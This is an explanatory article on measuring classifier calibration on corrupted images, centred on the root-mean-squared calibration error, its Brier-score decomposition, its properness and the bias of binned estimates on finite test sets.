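# Calibration error on corrupted images and the root-mean-squared calibration measure

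## What calibration means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog breeds, road signs or types of skin lesion. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which users read as the probability that the class is right. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and for years researchers measured their calibration mainly on clean photographs similar to the training set. Blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression make photographs less like the training set, and usually lower a network's accuracy faster than its confidence. The root-mean-squared (RMS) calibration error is one way to measure the resulting gap.

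### From pixels to a confidence

A network takes in the pixel values of an image and computes one score per class, the logit. A logit can be any real number and means nothing as a probability. The softmax function converts the K logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into K positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value. Suppose a network with three classes (dog, wolf, fox) computes the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the softmax probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The network therefore predicts "dog" with about 84% confidence.

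Nothing in the formula makes that 84% a frequency. Halve all three logits and the prediction is still "dog", now with 63% confidence. Which number is better depends on how often the network is right when it outputs such a number, and only labelled images can settle that. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition formally. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a network has perfect calibration if

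$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This condition concerns only the top class. A stricter condition requires every entry of the probability vector to match a frequency, including the 11% for "wolf". *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes both conditions and uses the top-class one because it is more practical. The RMS calibration error for image classifiers is also based on the top-class condition.

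### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the reliability diagram

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration is a property of groups of predictions. If a network makes 1,000 predictions, each with 90% confidence, it should get 900 of them right to be calibrated. If it gets 800 right, its accuracy is 80% and it is overconfident by ten points. A user who trusted the 90% would have expected 100 mistakes and got 200. If it gets 970 right, it is underconfident by seven points.

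A reliability diagram shows such gaps over the whole range of confidence. It plots each group of predictions as a point or bar, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, with overconfident predictions below it and underconfident ones above. The group above, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, falls below the line. A point far from the diagonal may represent a dozen images or ten thousand. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show this number, so they print a histogram of the confidences alongside it.

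The most common summary in a single number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Naeini and others. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the absolute difference between the accuracy and the mean confidence, and then it averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

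$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here is an invented test of 2,000 predictions, with the earlier group as its first row.

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 10 points overconfident |
| 70% | 600 | 390 | 65% | 5 points overconfident |
| 50% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 5 points underconfident |

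The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.5 points. A cruder check, comparing the overall mean confidence (76%) with the overall accuracy (70.5%), gives a gap of only 5.5 points because the underconfident third row partly cancels the other two. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation but discards the direction of the error, so one cannot tell from an ECE of 7.5 points whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The RMS calibration error squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values, which gives large gaps more weight.

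Both measures depend on the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) count this dependence as a major limitation of ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets.

### Accuracy is a separate matter

A classifier that picks at random among ten equally common classes and always outputs 10% confidence is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a training method that mixes altered copies of each image, uses a random classifier of this kind to separate calibration error from classification error. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the less obvious example of a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input.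 If 70% of a hospital's X-rays show healthy lungs, a program that outputs "healthy, 70%" for each of them has a calibration error of zero but never finds a sick patient.

A more accurate classifier can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 27.83% but had an ECE of 16.53%. They then divided the ResNet's logits by one fitted number, as in the halving example above. The ECE fell by a factor of about thirteen, to 1.26%. The predicted classes, and therefore the classification error, stayed the same, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest.

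Guo and colleagues explain the ResNet's overconfidence in terms of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the loss can still fall if the probabilities move closer to 1. Training therefore keeps raising confidence after there is little left to learn about the training labels. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose. Guo and colleagues found that larger and less regularised networks were more overconfident, but they do not claim to have shown that network size or any other design choice causes the problem.

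It is no longer generally true that modern networks are overconfident. Minderer and colleagues found that two families without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some newer networks are underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer, and ConvNeXt's calibration error came from underconfidence.

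Training data and task matter as well as architecture. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text, are overconfident, while models trained on class labels are slightly underconfident. That difference is not firmly established, because Minderer and colleagues had judged CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), every general-purpose vision-language model tested, from three model families, was still overconfident, with a mean confidence above its accuracy on questions about medical images. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

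### Why a corrupted photograph is a hard case

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Corruption is a kind of shift that changes the input but not the correct answer, as when fog obscures a dog. The model's confidence on corrupted images can therefore still be compared with its accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish corruption from inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a house number shown to a network that classifies animals and vehicles. Those inputs have no correct answer, so the comparison isn't possible.

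A calibrated network can still misclassify images. If fog cuts its accuracy from 90% to 60%, its confidence drops to match, so its user knows to be careful. But ordinary training does not optimise for this drop in confidence. The loss penalises confident mistakes only on the training images, so if none of them contains fog, training never directly lowers the network's confidence on foggy images. At test time, the softmax function normalises the logits without an extra output for "unlike anything in the training set", and a wrong class can lead by as wide a margin as a right one. Fitting a correction on clean held-out images doesn't solve this either, since Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

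Hendrycks and colleagues cite a rise in classification error from 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images to 64% on corrupted ones. A network with these error rates that was calibrated on the ordinary images would have a mean confidence of 78% on them. If its mean confidence stayed the same on the corrupted images, it would be 42 points above the network's accuracy of 36%. The gap would be smaller for a network that started out underconfident.

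*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes overconfidence under distribution shift to high-frequency patterns, meaning fine texture and sharp edges. It argues that networks use these patterns as shortcuts to very peaked predictions, and that most shifts alter them. The claim that networks rely on high-frequency patterns has decent support. Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns of one frequency at a time to the CIFAR-10 test images (small photographs in ten classes). The error rate of an ordinarily trained network went above 80% for high frequencies, while low frequencies did little harm. But the error rate alone cannot show whether the network's predictions were overconfident or its probabilities became flat and unsure.

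Artificial corruption is practical for research because, as *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) points out, it modifies the image and keeps the task fixed. The experimenter has the same picture with and without the damage, and already knows the label. The shifts that occur in hospitals are messier. Roschewitz and colleagues studied new scanners, different staining of tissue samples and changes in the patient population, and warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not always carry over to shifts like these.

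### What inflated confidence costs

Anyone who acts on a classifier's confidence as well as its predicted class needs that confidence to be reliable. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely on its other sensors for braking when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle. In medicine, the system usually accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a physician. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, measures calibration because doctors at a hospital that supplied no training images can use a screening score only if it is still a reliable probability there.

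Suppose a clinic decides that one wrong automatic diagnosis is as bad as ten extra reviews by a physician. Accepting a prediction that has probability $p$ of being right then has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$ reviews, and sending it to the physician uses one. Accepting has the lower expected loss whenever $p$ is above 0.9, so the clinic sets its threshold at 90%.

If the network is calibrated and 7,000 of 10,000 clean images pass the threshold with a mean confidence of 96%, about 280 of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. These errors are equivalent to 2,800 physician reviews, fewer than the 7,000 needed to check every accepted image, so accepting the diagnoses without review is the better choice.

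Now suppose a worn scanner blurs the images. The system accepts only 5,000 automatically, with a mean confidence of 95%, but the network is right on just 75% of them. The clinic expects 250 errors among these images and gets 1,250, which cost as much as 12,500 reviews. It would do better to turn off automatic acceptance and review all 5,000 by hand. Nobody watching the referrals would notice the problem, because sending the physician 5,000 images instead of the usual 3,000 looks like sensible caution.

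A higher threshold might fix this, but the clinic can't choose one without labelled images from the worn scanner. Ovadia and colleagues note that with enough labelled samples from the new distribution, one can compare confidence with accuracy and adjust the confidence, but the data may shift after deployment. Underconfidence is also a problem, because predictions that are right 95% of the time but carry 85% confidence are sent to the physician unnecessarily. Hekler and colleagues suggest that in medicine, underconfidence is often preferable to overconfidence.

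### The steps of the measurement

To measure calibration on corrupted images, researchers proceed as follows.

1. **Corrupt the images.** They take labelled test images and apply one corruption at one strength, leaving the labels alone. The network should not have trained on that corruption; Hendrycks and colleagues removed every overlapping operation from their training method for this reason.
2. **Record confidence and correctness.** They run the network on each image and store two numbers: the confidence, and a 1 or a 0 for a right or wrong prediction.
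3. **Group the predictions.** Almost every image has its own confidence value, and the accuracy of a single prediction is only ever 0 or 1, so accuracy at a given confidence needs a group of neighbours. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, sort the predictions by confidence and cut the list into groups of equal size. Hendrycks and colleagues do the same for images, with 100 predictions to a group.
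4. **Compare.** In each group they subtract the accuracy from the mean confidence. A positive result means overconfidence.
5. **Summarise.** They combine the gaps into one number, weighting each group by its size: the average absolute gap for ECE, the root of the average squared gap for the RMS calibration error. A run on the clean originals gives the baseline. Scoring each corruption separately before averaging prevents opposite errors from cancelling, which is also why the oral cancer study computes calibration for each held-out set of images before it takes the mean.

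## How the RMS calibration error is defined

The RMS calibration error is the counterpart of ECE with squared gaps. With $\hat{Y}$ and $Y$ as before and $C$ for the confidence of a randomly drawn prediction, the definition is

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\Bigl[\bigl(P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c\bigr)^2\Bigr]}$$

In this formula, $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c)$ is the accuracy among all predictions with confidence $c$, and subtracting $c$ gives the gap between accuracy and confidence. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_C$ averages the squared gaps, weighting each by how often the network outputs that confidence. The square root puts the result back on the probability scale. A value of 0 means perfect calibration, and the maximum is 1, for a network that is certain of every prediction and always wrong.

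In the invented test of 2,000 predictions above, half had a gap of 10 points and the other half a gap of 5. The mean squared gap is 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00625. Its square root, the RMS calibration error, is 7.9 points, slightly more than the ECE of 7.5.

The average is over a particular set of images. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a confidence function and a distribution of inputs together. A network therefore has separate RMS errors for clean and foggy photographs.

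### From tweets to corrupted images

Nguyen and O'Connor defined the measure in 2015 for programs that analyse text. Each label was 0 or 1 and recorded, for example, whether a tweet was happy or whether a word was a noun. The program output a probability $q$ that the label was 1. The Brier score, a standard score for such forecasts, is the mean squared difference between $q$ and the label. Nguyen and O'Connor split this score into a calibration term and a refinement term, using a result they credit to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). The RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term.

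Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, also splits in this way, but its calibration term can grow without limit when a probability is close to 0. Confidence and measured accuracy both contain estimation error, and Nguyen and O'Connor did not start from cross-entropy because they suspected that small errors near 0 would distort the result.

Their comparison of two tweet classifiers shows that the measure captures a difference that F1, a common measure of classification quality, does not. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the words of a text as independent, had a slightly higher F1 than logistic regression (73.8% against 72.9%) but also a much higher RMS calibration error (0.105 against 0.041).

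Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the measure to classifiers with many classes by changing the forecast event to "the prediction is correct" and using the confidence in the predicted class as the forecast probability. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same formula in the AugMix paper to score networks on corrupted images.

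### The Brier decomposition

The split takes only a few lines to derive. Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a$ be the accuracy at confidence $C$. The Brier score is the average of $(C - Z)^2$. Adding and subtracting $a$ inside the bracket and multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-Z)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(C-a)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(C-a)(a-Z)] + \mathbb{E}[(a-Z)^2]$$

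At any fixed confidence, $C - a$ is a constant and $Z$ averages to $a$, so $a - Z$ averages to zero and the middle term vanishes. In the last term, $Z$ is 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $a(1-a)$. This leaves

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Z)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-a)^2]}_{\text{squared RMS calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

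Refinement is low when the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two calibrated networks can both be right 70% of the time and still differ in refinement. If one outputs 70% for every image, its refinement is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the other outputs 95% for half the images and 45% for the rest, its refinement is about 0.148. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, but users can decide which predictions to check from the confidence of only the second network.

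A good deal of miscalibration can have little effect on the Brier score. In the invented test, the squared RMS error is 0.00625 and the refinement is about 0.198, so the Brier score is 0.204 and miscalibration makes up about 3% of it. If a network's Brier score rises on corrupted images, the network may be separating right from wrong answers less well, may be worse calibrated, or both, and the Brier score alone is not enough to tell which.

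In an appendix to the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that adding refinement to the squared RMS error gives the Brier score. That is true of the Brier score for the event "the prediction is correct". It is not true of the multiclass Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all the class probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \mathbb{1}[Y = k])^2$$

In the earlier photograph, the network gave 84% to "dog", 11% to "wolf" and 4% to "fox". If the animal is a wolf or a fox, the score for the event is 0.84², about 0.71. The multiclass score is about 1.50 for a wolf and 1.64 for a fox, because the network gave "wolf" a higher probability. Subtracting a squared RMS error from a published Brier score to get the refinement therefore requires knowing which Brier score was published.

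### Squared and absolute gaps

The version with absolute gaps is the quantity that ECE estimates. In the Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues call it the MAD calibration error and note that it is a lower bound for the RMS error. The reason is that a variance cannot be negative. If $g$ is the absolute gap at a randomly drawn confidence, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 = \text{Var}(g) \ge 0$$

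so the root of the average squared gap is at least as large as the average gap. The two are equal only if the gap has the same size everywhere. Here are two classifiers with the same absolute error:

| Classifier | Gap on half the predictions | Gap on the other half | Absolute error | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.141 |

The RMS error is also at most the square root of the absolute error, because no gap $g$ exceeds 1 and so $g^2$ is never larger than $g$. If the absolute error is 0.10, the RMS error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.316. A classifier reaches the upper end if it is calibrated on nine tenths of its predictions and completely certain, but always wrong, on the remaining tenth.

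Squaring makes one gap of 20 points count as worse than two gaps of 10. That seems a reasonable default, but it does not suit every use. If the clinic described earlier used classifier B, and all of B's 20-point gaps were in low-confidence predictions, the physician would review those predictions anyway and the miscalibration would do no harm. Classifier A's smaller gap, however, would affect the predictions that the clinic accepts.

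The choice between the two versions can change which network appears worse calibrated, as it did in the Outlier Exposure paper. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets. They gave a copy of each network extra training, called "exposure", to make it spread its probability evenly over the classes on images from a large unrelated collection. They fitted a temperature for each network on held-out training images, then tested on equal numbers of ordinary test images and images that belonged to none of the classes, counting every prediction on the latter as wrong. The errors below are percentages.

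| Training data | RMS, without exposure | RMS, with exposure | Absolute, without exposure | Absolute, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 22.3 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

Exposure reduced calibration error on every dataset by both measures. Among the four networks without exposure, the SVHN network had the highest RMS error but a lower absolute error than both CIFAR networks. Its RMS error was about twice its absolute error, which suggests that large calibration gaps on some predictions caused most of its RMS error.

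An appendix to this paper gives RMS errors of 9.50% for the CIFAR-10 network with exposure and 6.15% for one trained with the outliers from the start. These look like copying errors, because both figures are identical to the networks' false-positive rates in the same paragraph, and the results table gives an RMS error of 9.3% for the first network.

In this test, the ideal confidence on an image with no correct class is zero, but with $K$ classes the largest softmax probability cannot fall below $1/K$, which is 10% for ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rescaled the confidences so that they ran from 0 to 1 instead of from $1/K$ to 1. This lowered the RMS error of the SVHN network without exposure from 22.3% to 20.8%. The Tiny ImageNet network has 200 classes, so its minimum confidence was already 0.5%, and its error fell only from 12.0% to 11.9%. The adjustment makes little sense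 for corrupted images, where 10% is the right confidence for a guess among ten classes, as with the random classifier above.

### Is the squared version a proper scoring rule?

The Outlier Exposure paper gives another reason to prefer squares. It describes the absolute version as "an improper scoring rule due to its use of absolute differences". A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

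The claim about absolute differences is right for single predictions. Suppose a prediction has a 70% chance of being correct. Reporting 70% confidence gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30. With squared errors, the honest report has the lower expected error, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Both calibration errors compare a confidence with the accuracy of all the predictions that share it, rather than scoring each prediction separately, so the advantage of squaring mostly disappears. The program that outputs "healthy, 70%" for every X-ray has a gap of zero, squared or not. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives a constant confidence of this kind as a reason not to judge confidence by calibration alone. A forecaster who knew the true probability for every image would also score zero,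 no better than the constant, so the RMS calibration error is not strictly proper. The Brier score for a fixed two-valued event is strictly proper because it includes the refinement term that the RMS error omits.

On a finite test set, an honest forecaster can have a higher calibration error than a dishonest one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* with $n$ outcomes whose true probabilities are $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on up to 1. The honest reports are all different, so a measure that groups only identical values compares each report with a single outcome of 0 or 1. If a forecaster always reports ½, all the outcomes fall into one group and the noise averages out. Lu and colleagues use the absolute error, but the RMS error has the same problem. With 10,000 outcomes, the honest forecaster's RMS error is about 0.41 and the constant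 forecaster's is about 0.004.

Squaring helps when predictions with similar confidence are grouped together. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) observes that under earlier calibration measures, a miscalibrated forecaster can have a lower expected error than a truthful one. For binary outcomes, it proposes a squared error over groups of equal size. Lu and colleagues extend the proof. The expected squared error splits into a bias, which is zero for honest reports, and a noise term that does not depend on the reports, so forecasters cannot lower their expected error by lying. With equal groups, their measure is the squared RMS error up to a constant factor. The proof covers the squared error but not its root, so it only partly supports the claim in the Outlier Exposure paper.

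It also fails for image classifiers, because a classifier's top prediction determines the event it is scored on. Suppose there are 100 classes and a photograph is equally likely to show a husky or a malamute. A network that reports these probabilities predicts one of the two breeds with 50% confidence. In groups of 100 such predictions, chance alone produces an expected squared gap of 0.0025. Another network could spread its probability almost evenly over all 100 classes and give "teapot" the highest probability, at just over 1%. It would always be wrong, but its expected squared gap would be lower, at about 0.0001. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for each wrong prediction.

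They also tested whether the flaw matters in practice, using CIFAR-100 classifiers after temperature scaling. With both the absolute and squared versions of the usual top-class error, changing the number of groups could reverse the ranking, making better classifiers look less calibrated. The corrected error gave stable rankings. However, their guarantee about rankings assumes that the networks are already close to calibrated, and they warn against applying it to badly miscalibrated ones, which may well include networks tested on heavily corrupted images.

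Truthfulness isn't sufficient either. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out that a measure which is zero for every forecast is perfectly truthful but uninformative. The better arguments for the RMS version are its place in the Brier decomposition and the extra weight it gives to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

### What the measure leaves out

Like ECE, the RMS error discards the direction of the gaps, so it needs a reliability diagram beside it.

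The measure also uses only the largest probability the network gives for each image. Classwise calibration, which Lu and colleagues trace to Kull and others (2019), is stricter because it checks the probabilities for each class separately. For example, of the images to which the network gives a 30% probability for "wolf", 30% must be wolves, whether or not "wolf" is the top class.

A network can have top-class calibration without classwise calibration. Suppose that it predicts "dog" with 80% confidence on 1,000 images and is right on 900, and predicts "wolf" with 80% confidence on another 1,000 and is right on 700. Its accuracy at 80% confidence is 80%, so the top-class gap is zero, although the network is underconfident about dogs and overconfident about wolves. Classwise calibration guarantees top-class calibration only above 50% confidence, because a class with more than half the probability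 is always the top class. A class with a probability of 40% may or may not be. When there are many classes, a plain average of the classwise errors can also hide serious top-class errors. With 1,000 classes, the average probability is 0.1%, so most gaps are tiny and the average is small even if the network's top-class confidence is badly calibrated.

Rare confident mistakes are the third omission, and the reason why Hendrycks and colleagues added another score to the Outlier Exposure paper. If a classifier is almost always right and gives everything high confidence, including its few mistakes, its calibration error is low. Their Soft F1 score treats mistakes as the thing to detect and one minus the confidence as the strength of the alarm. With $m_i = 1$ for a mistake and 0 otherwise, it is

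$$\text{Soft F1} = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,m_i}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl[(1-c_i) + m_i\bigr]}$$

and higher is better. Consider two networks that each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 predictions. One outputs 98% for everything. The other outputs 100% for 960 images, all of them correct, and 50% for the remaining 40, half of them correct. Both have an RMS error of zero, but the Soft F1 score is 0.02 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

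By the definition used here, the first network is perfectly calibrated, although the paper describes the problem as systematic miscalibration that the other measures miss. The network lacks separation between right and wrong answers, which is what refinement measures. Soft F1 can also reward exaggerated doubt. If the second network lowered its confidence on the 40 doubtful images from 50% to zero, its Soft F1 score would rise to 0.67, but its RMS error would also rise, from zero to 10 points.

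In the Outlier Exposure test, the exposed networks had higher Soft F1 scores on all four datasets, and on SVHN the score rose from 52.1% to 87.9%. But the score is meant for cases where errors are rare, and at least half of the predictions in that test counted as mistakes.

### Use beyond images

The formula needs only a confidence for each answer and whether that answer was right, so it isn't limited to images. Researchers now use it widely for language models. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask a model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then compute the RMS calibration error over all the questions.

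As with images, the event is "the answer is correct", but the confidence is a number that the model writes down rather than a softmax probability over a fixed list of classes. It therefore has no floor at $1/K$ and may differ from the model's internal probabilities. A poor score thus means that the stated numbers are unreliable.

Every model in the 2025 paper had an RMS error above 70%. A model that stated 85% confidence on every question and got 10% of them right would have an error of 75%, so errors this large require models that are very confident and nearly always wrong. The errors were this large partly because Phan and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading language models and rejected those the models answered correctly, which lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence. Corrupting images has a similar effect on an image classifier's accuracy and confidence.

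*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues against treating this error as a measure of hallucination, meaning confident invention. The calibration error is zero for a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence, but 100% for a model that states the same confidence and always answers correctly.

Other benchmarks have adopted the measure with small changes. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) adapts it to numerical forecasts by comparing each confidence level, such as 95%, with the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests automated theorem proving, each model states how likely its proof is to pass an external check.

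Papers calculate RMS calibration error in different ways. *TCSAlgBench* follows Humanity's Last Exam and sets the group size to 40 predictions. *AssertBench* (2025), which tests whether language models stand by their own judgements, uses groups of 50. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* also cites Humanity's Last Exam for the measure but describes it with 20 bins of equal width.

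## Estimating the error from a finite test set

The definition of the RMS calibration error requires the model's accuracy at every confidence, which Nguyen and O'Connor note would take an infinite amount of data to measure. In a finite test set, almost every image has its own confidence. Every published figure is therefore an estimate from pooled predictions, and the pooling method can change it by several points.

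### Adaptive binning

Nguyen and O'Connor's procedure has one setting, the target bin size β. It runs as follows.

1. Sort the $N$ predictions by confidence, lowest first.
2. Put the first β predictions into one bin, the next β into another, and so on.
3. If the last bin has fewer than β predictions, merge it with the bin before it.
4. In each bin $B_i$, compute the mean confidence $\hat{q}_i$ and the accuracy $\hat{p}_i$.
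5. Square the difference between them, weight it by the bin's share of the predictions, add up the results and take the root.

With $T$ for the number of bins, the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,(\hat{q}_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}$$

Suppose β = 4 and the confidences of ten predictions, in order, are 0.42, 0.51, 0.60, 0.67, 0.78, 0.84, 0.89, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. The first four form one bin and the next four another. The last two are too few for their own bin, so they go in the second bin.

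| Confidences | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.67 | 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 0.78 to 0.99 | 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.0544 |

The weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0544, or about 0.0337. The estimated RMS error is the square root of this, 0.183, or 18.3 percentage points, but ten predictions are too few for a reliable estimate.

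An alternative to adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, is to divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, as Guo and colleagues did. Nguyen and O'Connor had rejected equal widths because the confidences of language models cluster near 0 and 1. When they tested a program that estimates whether a word is a noun, intervals of width 0.1 or 0.02 gave very uncertain accuracies in the middle of the scale, where there were few predictions, but bins of 1,000 predictions kept the uncertainty small everywhere. The standard error of the accuracy in a bin of $\beta$ predictions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/\beta}$, which never exceeds $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the adaptive bins in their work on outliers.

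Nguyen and O'Connor set β to 5,000 in their experiments. The AugMix paper uses bins of 100, which splits the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 100 bins. The standard error is at most 0.7 percentage points with bins of 5,000 and 5 points with bins of 100.

### Noise pushes the estimate up

Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated and outputs 70% for every image. In a bin of 100 predictions, we expect 70 to be right, but by chance 65 or 76 may be. Squaring makes the gap positive in both cases, so gaps from different bins cannot cancel when the formula adds them up.

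The size of this effect follows from the binomial distribution. If each of β predictions has probability $p$ of being right, the accuracy $\hat{p}$ in the bin has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/\beta$. For a calibrated network the mean confidence is also $p$, so the expected squared gap is just that variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-\hat{p})^2\bigr] = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

With β = 100 and a confidence of 70%, this is 0.0021, and the calibrated network scores about 4.6 points instead of zero. With a constant confidence of 95%, it scores about 2.2 points. On about 95% of test sets of 10,000 images, the calibrated 70% network would score between 3.9 and 5.2 points.

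For a miscalibrated network, let $a$ be the true accuracy in a bin, $g$ the true gap between mean confidence and $a$, and $e = \hat{p} - a$ the chance error in the measured accuracy. The measured gap is $g - e$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-e)^2\bigr] = g^2 - 2g\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] = g^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{\beta}$$

because $e$ averages to zero. Averaging over the bins turns $a(1-a)$ into refinement, the second term of the Brier decomposition. If the bins are narrow enough for the accuracy to be nearly constant inside each, then

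$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}^2] \approx (\text{true error})^2 + \frac{\text{refinement}}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of test images. If β stays at 100, a larger test set produces more bins, but each is as noisy as before. Even a perfectly calibrated network therefore has a measured error of about $\sqrt{\text{refinement}/\beta}$, whatever the size of the test set. If the number of bins is fixed instead, this error shrinks as the test set grows. The figures below are for a calibrated network with a refinement of 0.16.

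| Test images | Floor with 100 predictions per bin | Floor with 15 bins of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 50,000 | 4.0 points | 0.7 points |

Corrupting the images changes the floor. Suppose refinement is 0.04 on clean photographs and 0.16 on foggy ones, because fog makes more of the network's answers uncertain. A perfectly calibrated network would score 2.0 points on the clean images and 4.0 on the foggy ones. Its measured calibration error would double even though its confidence fell by the right amount. Very strong corruption can lower the floor again. If only 10% of the answers are right and the confidence does not distinguish them from the wrong ones, refinement is 0.09 and the floor is 3.0 points.

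Papers seldom report refinement, but they nearly always report overall accuracy, $A$, and refinement cannot exceed $A(1-A)$. At the ImageNet error rates mentioned earlier, 22% on clean images and 64% on corrupted ones, the floor with β = 100 is therefore at most 4.1 and 4.8 points, respectively. Smaller bins raise the floor, which could reach 7.1 points with the groups of 50 in *AssertBench* and 7.9 with the groups of 40 in *TCSAlgBench*.

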